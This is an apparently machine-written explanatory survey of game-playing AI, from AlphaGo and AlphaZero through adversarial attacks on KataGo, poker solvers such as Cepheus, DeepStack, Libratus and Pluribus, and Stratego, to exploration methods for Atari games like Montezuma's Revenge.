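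To judge a new position, AlphaGo averages two estimates. One is the value network's output *v* and the other is the result *z* of a fast playout:

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

With λ at 0.5, a position scores 0.7 if the network values it at 0.4 and the playout from it is won (+1). When the team tested AlphaGo with the value network and no playouts, it still beat every other program. The even mixture of the two won at least 95% of its games against versions with other settings.

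AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional (the highest rank is 9-dan). In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger player. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and better judgement of each position had replaced most of the search.

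### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so its success didn't show how far a program could get with only the rules and the final result. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games, the hand-designed inputs and the random playouts. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network that takes in the board and produces move probabilities *p* and a value *v*. The network starts with random weights, and training repeats three steps.

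First, the program plays against itself. At each position it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network. The search produces improved move probabilities, called π, based on how often it visited each move. The program picks its move according to π.

Second, when the game ends, the program scores it under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a strict version of Go's rules that works even if the players have not settled every boundary. Each position from the game then gets a label *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

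Third, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. If the network gave a value of 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. Suppose the search gave three moves 70%, 20% and 10%, and the network gave them 40%, 40% and 20%. The term is 0.99, and would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The third term discourages very large weights, to keep the network from memorising its training data.

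The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets for the next network. This loop avoids much of the difficulty of a sparse reward. Each game has only one result, but the search gives the network a target to learn from at every move. The search can do this because the program can try moves in the simulator, take them back and try others.

AlphaGo Zero replaced its old network with a new one only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 test games. At 0.4 seconds per move and 300 moves per game, those games would take about 13 hours if played one after another, and much less if played in parallel. Deep Blue would need 67 days to play 400 games at tournament speed.

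After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A network of the same design that the team trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. Deep Thought's programmers had found something similar in chess 30 years earlier. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later chose some new ones over them. It was slow to master "ladders", long zigzag captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

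The team also tested the effect of network design by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a newer design from image recognition, the residual network, raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Researchers published the residual design only in 2015, so nobody could have used it in 1997, even though the results of Go games were already clear.

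### AlphaZero's return to chess and shogi

DeepMind then generalised the program and applied it to chess and shogi as well. The algorithm, called AlphaZero, started from random play in each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report these matches against the leading programs:

| Game | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero | Training time |
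|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games | 13 days |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. NeuroChess's weak play in the 1990s had left open whether learning from results could work in chess. AlphaZero showed that it could, given a better network, tree search during training, and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games.

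Since the algorithm was nearly the same in all three games, the training times offer a rough comparison of difficulty. Go took about 35 times as long as chess for the same number of updates to the network, presumably because Go games are longer and the board is larger. Go does not look harder when measured in updates, since AlphaZero needed 74,000 to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee and 300,000 to overtake Stockfish at chess. But that comparison is uneven, because Stockfish was much further ahead of human players than that version of AlphaGo was.

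Go may suit these networks better than chess does. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that the networks apply the same pattern detectors all over the board. Captures in Go depend on neighbouring points and work the same way everywhere, whereas a chess queen can cross the whole board and pawns move in only one direction. Go was by far the harder game for older programs, so a game's difficulty depends partly on the methods available at the time.

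### Computing power and the forecasts

Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. They count about 36,000 processors for AlphaGo, 75 times Deep Blue's 480 chess processors, and take each modern processor to be 100 times better. The figure of 36,000 depends on counting each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips as 16 processors. Some of those chips had about 65,000 multiplying units each, so the true ratio may be much higher.

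Faster computers were therefore probably necessary, but this ratio does not measure how much computing Go required. AlphaGo Zero won its 100–0 match using 4 specialised chips against an opponent that used 48. Even without search, its fully trained network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui with 176 graphics processors. The estimate also covers only the hardware used in the match, and these programs do most of their computing during training.

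Across the history of Go programs, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as in chess. But computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation in strength in Go, compared with 88% in chess. That is consistent with new methods sometimes producing large jumps in strength. The Go ratings are also less exact, however, because Thompson and colleagues had to infer many of them from ranks and handicaps.

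Forecasters generally expected Go to take longer than it did. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans. In his 2015 talk, Müller cited a colleague's guess of under ten years and warned that it might never happen. AlphaGo beat Fan that October. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team had built Chinook, then predicted that Lee would win the next match.

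The handicaps made a forecast of about ten more years reasonable. Programs had gone from needing 11 stones to needing 4 in roughly 17 years, against stronger opponents, and at that pace they would have reached zero in about another ten. The forecasters were projecting the progress of existing methods, and neural networks led to faster progress than that. They all knew that a game of Go has a clear winner, but this didn't help them predict when programs would stop needing a handicap.

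Self-play required a clear result and a simulator, but Go already had both in 1997. The changes between Deep Blue and AlphaGo were in search methods, neural networks and computing power.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

In January 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Open-source programs soon reached a similar level, and anyone with a good graphics card can now run one that plays far better than any human. Outside researchers could then look for weaknesses in these programs.

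In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source program, which had also learned through self-play. They kept KataGo fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a second program to beat it. Their first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early. Under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go, dead stones left on the board still count, so KataGo lost games that human players would have awarded to it. Many Go players objected that the attack exploited the scoring rules and showed no weakness in play, so even a Go result can be disputed when people haven't agreed on the exact rules.

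In the next attack, which did not depend on scoring, the attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program online.

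KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions with such rings to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. One was to repeatedly train new attackers and then train KataGo against them, and the other was to use a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the ring attack. Longer search reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. No published defence had solved the problem by then, even though Go has perfect scoring and allows unlimited practice.

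Self-play helps to explain how the weakness survived millions of games. The reward depends only on who won each game, so it cannot correct a misjudgement about positions that neither side reaches or can exploit. Two copies of a program tend to share the same blind spot, so neither exploits it in the other. Matches against professionals who play normal Go are unlikely to reveal it either.

A win-or-loss reward also treats all wins alike. AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, which is why some of its late moves against Lee looked like mistakes to commentators. That choice is right if only winning matters. A program can therefore beat every strong opponent it faces and still make errors that a weaker player could exploit, as Handtalk's loss to Gailly had shown in 1998.

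## Poker: skill when luck decides each hand

A hand of poker has as definite a result as a game of Go, but the weaker player often wins it. Poker has the objective truth on Wei's list of properties but not the low noise, so it is a good test of how much a noisy check holds AI back.

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four betting rounds. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. Limit poker fixes the size of each bet, while no-limit poker lets players bet everything they have. One player starts with a forced bet called the big blind, and researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). Someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable edge.

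### How many hands it takes

The average result over *n* hands has a standard error of s/√n, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single hand. To tell an edge *d* from zero at two standard errors, one needs

n = (2s / d)²

In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch, Schmid and colleagues had a weak no-limit program play a million hands against itself and found a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand. Detecting an edge of 0.05 big blinds (50 mbb) per hand therefore takes about 270,000 hands, and even then the test would detect it only about half the time. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that professionals playing four tables at once get through about 180 hands an hour, so one person would need 1,500 hours. Limit poker has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, so the same edge takes 40,000 hands to detect.

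In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by an average of 91 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Poker players consider that a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues describe it as only on the edge of statistical significance.

Some recent tests are far too small to show which model plays better. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), several language models each played 100 hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters won an average of 2.8 big blinds per hand, and GPT-5 won 0.1. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, that difference of 2.7 has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could be luck.

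### Hidden cards and mixed strategies

Poker also differs from chess and Go in that players cannot see the whole position. A small betting game shows why this matters. Two chips are in the pot, and Ann holds a card, hidden from Ben, that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. Ann can check, which ends the hand, or bet one chip. If she bets, Ben can call or fold.

Ann should always bet a winner. If she never bluffs with a loser, Ben can fold whenever she bets, and she averages 1 chip per hand. If she always bluffs, Ben can always call, and she again averages 1 chip. She does better by bluffing with a third of her losers. Ben then faces three bets with a winner for every bluff. Calling wins him three chips against a bluff and loses him one against a winner, so he breaks even whether he calls or folds, and Ann averages 1.33 chips either way. By similar arithmetic, Ben should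 call two-thirds of the time, which makes Ann's bluffs break even.

A mixed strategy chooses between actions at random, with set probabilities. Ann's one-third and Ben's two-thirds form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who plays an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

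A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Never bluffing and always bluffing each have an exploitability of a third of a chip per hand.

The kind of tree search that chess and Go programs use also fails when cards are hidden, because it gives each position a single value. The value of Ann's bluff depends on how often Ben calls, which should depend on how often she bluffs. She therefore can't decide how to play a losing hand without also deciding how she would have played a winning one.

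### Learning from regret

Programs can find equilibria by a method called regret matching. After each round of practice, the program calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than its current mixture of actions. It adds these differences up over T rounds:

R_T(a) = Σ [ v_t(a) − v_t ], summed over t from 1 to T

Here v_t(a) is the value of action *a* in round *t*, and v_t is the average value of the mixture it played. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

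σ(a) = max(R_T(a), 0) / Σ max(R_T(b), 0), summed over all actions b

Suppose Ann and Ben both learn this way, starting from 50%. The table follows Ann's decision when she holds a loser.

| Round | Ann bluffs | Ben calls | Value of a bluff | Total regret for bluffing | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | −1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
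| 3 | 25% | 100% | −1 | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −1 | −1.50 | +1.00 |

In round 1, bluffing is worth 0.5 chips and checking is worth 0, so Ann, who does each half the time, averages 0.25 and regrets not bluffing more. By round 2 Ben always calls, and she regrets not checking. Their frequencies keep rising and falling, but the averages over many rounds approach the equilibrium, where Ann bluffs one-third of the time and Ben calls two-thirds of the time.

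Real poker has many linked decisions. Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which researchers introduced in 2007, applies the same idea separately at every decision point. A decision point groups together all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as Ben facing a bet from a winner or from a loser. The value of an action there is

v(a) = Σ π(h) · u(h, a), summed over the hidden situations h

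where u(h, a) is what the action earns in situation *h*, and π(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to it. The player's own earlier choices do not count towards π(h), which is why the value is "counterfactual". In round 1, Ben faces a winner with probability 0.5 and a bluff with probability 0.25, so calling is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0.25.

Keeping regret low at every decision point keeps it low for the whole strategy, and in two-player games like poker the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. This takes far less work because the method stores a number for each action instead of one for each complete plan of play. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe a toy poker game with six cards that has 288 decision points but more than 10^86 complete plans.

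### Training without the luck

The program makes all these calculations directly from the rules, the deck and both players' current strategies. It can average the result over all the cards that could be dealt, so Ann and Ben don't have to play thousands of hands and count their chips.

In games too large for this, a version called Monte Carlo CFR deals random hands. After each simulated hand, it goes back to every decision one player made, tries the other actions and plays them out. A person at a real table never learns what would have happened after a different choice. Sampling brings back some noise, but the program can average it out by dealing millions more hands.

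During training, an exact simulator made up for poker's noisy outcomes. A program learning only from real hands would need about 270,000 of them to confirm a single improvement worth 50 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. The noise remained a serious obstacle in matches against people, who can't play millions of hands.

The first big success was Cepheus, which Bowling and colleagues announced in January 2015. It plays two-player limit hold'em, which has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that looked bad can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The program went through the entire game 1,579 times in 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

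Cepheus's final exploitability was 0.986 mbb. The team compared this with the margin of error that luck would leave after a lifetime of poker, which is about 1 mbb over 61 million hands (200 an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years). Even someone who played the best possible counter-strategy for all that time could not show with 95% confidence that Cepheus was beatable, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved. In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had written that solving full-scale poker would probably never be possible.

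Visitors to a website later played about 3.6 million hands against Cepheus, which won by 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb (95% interval). Most of the visitors were probably not strong players. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, the team sorted the regular visitors into five groups by their results on half of their hands, then measured each group on the other half. Cepheus still beat the best group by 87 mbb.

### DeepStack and Libratus

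No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to store. Earlier programs solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest of those sizes.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) tested three leading programs with a method called local best response, which uses a program's probabilities for every action to find a profitable reply, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, since a cleverer opponent might win more. Each program lost more than 3,000 mbb, over four times as much as it would have lost by folding every hand.

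Their own program, DeepStack, recomputes its strategy each time it has to act. It looks a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate what every possible private hand would be worth to each player. The team trained its main networks on 11 million random poker situations solved with CFR. Local best response lost at least 350 mbb to DeepStack in every setting.

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won by an average of 492 mbb per hand, with a 95% interval of ±220. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. This is nearly twice the figure for the weak program's games against itself, perhaps partly because the players had twice as many chips. With that much variation, detecting an edge of 50 mbb per hand would take more than 900,000 hands.

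The team narrowed the interval with AIVAT, Burch and colleagues' method for removing luck from results. Suppose the last card has a 20% chance of helping the program. AIVAT roughly estimates the program's prospects after each possible card, say +10 big blinds if the card helps and −2 if it doesn't. These estimates average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4 big blinds. AIVAT then adds this average to the actual result and subtracts the estimate for the card that was dealt.

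| Last card | Chance | Actual result | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 20% | +12 | 0.4 − 10 = −9.6 | +2.4 |
| Doesn't help | 80% | −3 | 0.4 + 2 = +2.4 | −0.6 |

The program breaks even on average with or without the corrections, but they cut the standard deviation from 6 to 1.2. The corrections always average to zero, because each is an average minus one of the values in that average. So bad estimates make the method less effective but don't favour either side, and a player can't improve an adjusted score by playing to suit the method.

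AIVAT treats the program's own random choices the same way, because their probabilities are known. It also averages over the other private hands the program could have held. It cannot correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

With AIVAT, DeepStack's margin became 486 ± 40 mbb, a precision that would otherwise have taken about 30 times as many hands. The adjustment greatly changed some individual results. Dmitry Lesnoy finished 3,000 hands 87 mbb ahead, but after adjustment he was 411 mbb behind. Martin Sturc was 515 mbb ahead before adjustment. Afterward, DeepStack led him by 70 ± 119 mbb, a margin too uncertain to show who had played better.

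Brown and Sandholm (2017) object that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands DeepStack's team had requested, and the top prize was 5,000 Canadian dollars. Brown and Sandholm's own program, Libratus, faced a harder test in January 2017, when it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists, who shared $200,000.

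Libratus played the early betting rounds from a strategy computed in advance, then solved the rest of each hand in more detail when it reached the later rounds. Overnight, it computed replies to bet sizes its opponents had often used but its strategy covered poorly. It won by 147 mbb per hand, a total of $1,766,250 in chips according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The reported p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of roughly 40 mbb. The calculation assumes that the hands are independent, although both sides changed their play during the match. This probably doesn't matter, because the margin is so large.

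### Three ways to check a poker program

Winning money shows that a program is better than the opponents it played. Beating professionals is more impressive, but even they may not know how to exploit a computer. Computing the best counter-strategy to a program measures its exploitability, which doesn't depend on luck or on which opponents it played.

These checks can disagree. The 2009 version of Hyperborean, a limit program from the University of Alberta, lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did (18.9 mbb compared with 22.5 mbb), but it was more exploitable (441 mbb compared with 267 mbb). In no-limit poker, Slumbot and another program, Act1, were within 20 mbb of each other head to head, yet Act1 was about 1,300 mbb less exploitable as measured by local best response. KataGo's losses to a weak attacking program showed the same problem in Go.

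Researchers can compute exact exploitability for two-player limit hold'em, but they have only lower bounds for full no-limit. Local best response, a method for computing such a bound, failed to exploit DeepStack, but a better search could still find a weakness.

With six players, winning money and beating professionals are the only checks that still work. Computing the best reply to fixed opponents would still make sense in principle, but playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which lemonade sellers each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller independently picks a different equilibrium, their positions are unlikely to be evenly spaced. Six poker players might likewise each follow a different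 equilibrium and end up with a combination of strategies that isn't an equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm designed their six-player program, Pluribus, only to beat strong humans consistently. It learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. It used Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), even though CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, Pluribus searches ahead, and its search lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. This discourages Pluribus from playing predictably.

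In one test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals from a group of 13. In another, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. The table compares Pluribus's results with those of the other programs.

| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | Two-player limit | Website visitors | 3,564,094 | 170 | ±5 (95% interval) |
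| DeepStack, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | ±40 (95% interval, with AIVAT) |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | Four specialists | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | Standard error 25 (with AIVAT) |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | One professional and five copies | 10,000 | 32 | Standard error 15 (with AIVAT) |

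The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Its win against five professionals was significant (p = 0.028) because the team used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the program was ahead. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb, so it would include zero. The second experiment also favoured Pluribus (p = 0.014), which makes luck a less likely explanation. Ferguson's individual loss of 25 mbb, with a standard error of 20, was not significant.

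### Stratego

Stratego also has hidden information, but its games are much longer, often lasting hundreds of moves. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, and tries to capture the other side's flag. The game has about 10^535 possible states, compared with 10^164 for Texas hold'em, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*.

In 2022, DeepMind announced DeepNash, which learned Stratego through self-play with a method designed to approach an equilibrium. It does not search ahead during play. The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer* reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people and 97% of its matches against other programs. It reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free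 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that its level of play surprised him.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* by adding search during play. Their program, Ataraxos, won 15 games, lost one and drew four against Pim Niemeijer, whom a veteran of the world championships calls the best player ever. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), de Boer considered it a large handicap for Ataraxos that Niemeijer could adapt to the program while it did not adapt to him.

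The match was long by Stratego standards because good play involves a lot of randomness, and weaker players beat top players more often than in chess. Even so, its 20 games gave stronger evidence than Pluribus's 10,000 hands, because many separate decisions contribute to the result of a long game, whereas a single poker hand may depend on one card. If the two sides had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in only about one in 3,900 such matches.

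A fast simulator has also made up for sparse rewards in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program only on wins and losses, using a simulator that can produce more than 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor. After a week of training on four such processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

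### Poker programs today

Programs now play two-player no-limit hold'em better than the best humans, and newer programs beat some of the strong ones from the 2010s. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) introduces a public test against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that beats Slumbot. Outside researchers have scrutinized six-player programs less. Brown and Sandholm published an outline of the algorithms behind Pluribus, their six-player program, but withheld the code because people play poker for money. Other researchers therefore could not attack the program itself as they attacked KataGo.

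General-purpose language models still lose to the best specialised program, but by less than might be expected. *PokerSkill* reports tests from May 2026 in which GPT-5.5, given an ordinary prompt, lost 132 ± 25 mbb per hand to GTO Wizard AI, while Slumbot lost 194 ± 41. A library of written poker rules also lost 132 mbb without a language model. When GPT-5.5 used the library, its loss fell to 57 ± 21. These figures are AIVAT estimates, and the runs with the library covered at least 5,000 hands each. They do not show that GPT-5.5 would beat Slumbot head to head, because how well a program does depends on its opponent.

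## Atari and the games whose rewards are rare

Chess, Go and poker differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of reward frequency. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are easier to compare because they all run on one emulator, software that imitates the console, and their scores are equally objective and quick to obtain. A program beat a human expert at Breakout in 2013, but no program learned to beat the average player at Pitfall from the screen and score alone until 2020. Ease of checking cannot explain this seven-year gap, because it was the same for both games.

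### The deep Q-network

DQN, short for deep Q-network, was the program that beat the expert at Breakout. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and it did better than a human expert on three. Its input was the last four screen images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. Each image was shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

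For each joystick action, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as it can afterwards. Each later reward counts 1% less for every decision that comes before it. After an action, the training procedure calculates a target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation and γ is 0.99. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce (y − Q(s, a))².

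Suppose the network estimates the value of a move to the left at 2.0. The agent makes the move, breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate from 2.0 toward that number. As in TD-Gammon, a reward gradually changes the estimates for the earlier moves that led to it.

Successive screens are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data. DQN therefore stores its last million experiences and learns from random samples of 32. It discovers new moves by acting at random. All its actions are random at the start, and the share falls to 10% over the first million frames. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.

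This rule is useless while every reward is zero. The target is then just 99% of another estimate, so all the estimates shrink towards zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any action.

In 2015 the team published results for 49 games, with 200 million frames of training on each. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints the scores. In the last column, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of a professional tester.

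| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN relative to tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 79% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

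DQN scored at least 75%, the team's threshold for human-level play, in 29 of the 49 games. The highest percentages are partly an artefact of the formula, which divides by the human tester's margin over random play. In Video Pinball that margin was only 1,041 points, so any decent score becomes a huge percentage. When *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) tested DQN from starting points taken from human games, the human did worse than random play at Video Pinball, and DQN did slightly worse than random play.

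The games at the bottom of the table rarely give points, but rare rewards do not explain all of DQN's failures. DQN reached only 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, which awards points for every dot, and 7% in Asteroids, which awards points for every rock the player shoots.

Faster checking did not help with the hardest game. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* describes a version of DQN that plays several copies of a game at once and cuts a full training run on a desktop computer from 25 hours to 9. It reached human level in 33 games but still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Each run used the same 200 million frames as before, so the program practiced faster but did not get more practice.

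### Why random exploration fails

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid of 24 rooms and earns no points until reaching a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), getting to the key requires climbing down a ladder, jumping to a pole, jumping to a platform, climbing down another ladder, jumping over an enemy and climbing a third ladder.

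Suppose an agent that moves at random gets through each of these six stages one time in ten. It must pass all six in the same attempt to reach the key, so the chances multiply and it succeeds in 0.1⁶ of its attempts, or one in a million. If the next reward requires six more stages that are equally hard, the agent gets there once in a trillion attempts. A simulator that runs a thousand attempts per second would need about 17 minutes to reach the key once and about 32 years to reach the next reward. If the game instead gave a reward after every stage, and the agent remembered what it had learned, it would need about ten attempts per stage, or 120 in total.

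The first key is easier to find than DQN's score of zero suggests. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), and DQN trained for 50 million steps. If it had moved at random throughout, it would probably have found the key about a hundred times. Burda, Edwards and colleagues report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that some algorithms average about 2,500 points without any special method of exploration. The multiplication of probabilities becomes a severe obstacle only in later rooms.

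### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely been in. If it has been in a situation N times, the bonus can be proportional to 1/√N. But an Atari agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so N would nearly always be zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability, based on the screens so far. If that probability is ρ before the model learns from a screen and ρ′ immediately afterwards, the "pseudo-count" is

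N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a screen has appeared 10 times among 1,000 screens. Its probability is 0.01, and one more appearance raises it to 11/1,001, or about 0.010989. The formula then gives 10, the true count. The formula also works for a new screen that resembles earlier ones, because a good model gives it a fairly high probability.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. DQN received a reward of 1 whenever it scored, however many points it gained, so the bonus mattered most where there were no points to gain. With the bonus, a version of DQN learned to get through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points, but Burda and colleagues give the method's average as 3,700.

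Burda and colleagues' own method, random network distillation, is simpler. It uses one neural network with random weights that never change, and a second that learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent visits. The predictions are good for familiar screens and bad for unfamiliar ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus.

Earlier methods had rewarded the agent for failing to predict the next screen. A known flaw is that such an agent might watch television static forever, because static is unpredictable. Burda and colleagues saw something similar when their emulator sometimes repeated the previous joystick action, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. An agent trained to seek unpredictable screens kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. A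 fixed random network always gives the same output for the same screen, so its output contains no such noise.

In otherwise nearly identical tests, the agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation, 400 with the next-screen bonus and 2,497 with no bonus. With random network distillation, it was the first program to beat the average human score of 4,753 without human demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state.

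The method averaged only −3 in Pitfall, where positive rewards are very rare and mistakes lose points. It also seldom finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has six doors but only four keys, and the last two doors lead to the end. The agent therefore has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors closed, although opening those would earn points immediately. A novelty bonus gives the agent little reason to save a key for a door many rooms away.

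### Go-Explore and Agent57

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, identified two further weaknesses of novelty bonuses. If a corridor splits and the agent tries the left side first, it uses up the bonus near the entrance. If it then goes right, it may later find too little bonus on the left to draw it back to the unexplored part. Even if it does go back, the random actions meant to help it explore can kill it on the way. When a route takes 100 precise steps and 10% of actions are random, the chance of completing it without a random action is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

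Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps a list of places it has reached and repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a place from the list, with a preference for promising or rarely visited ones.
2. Return to it by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take up to 100 random actions from there.
4. Add any new places to the list, along with the actions that led to them, and replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

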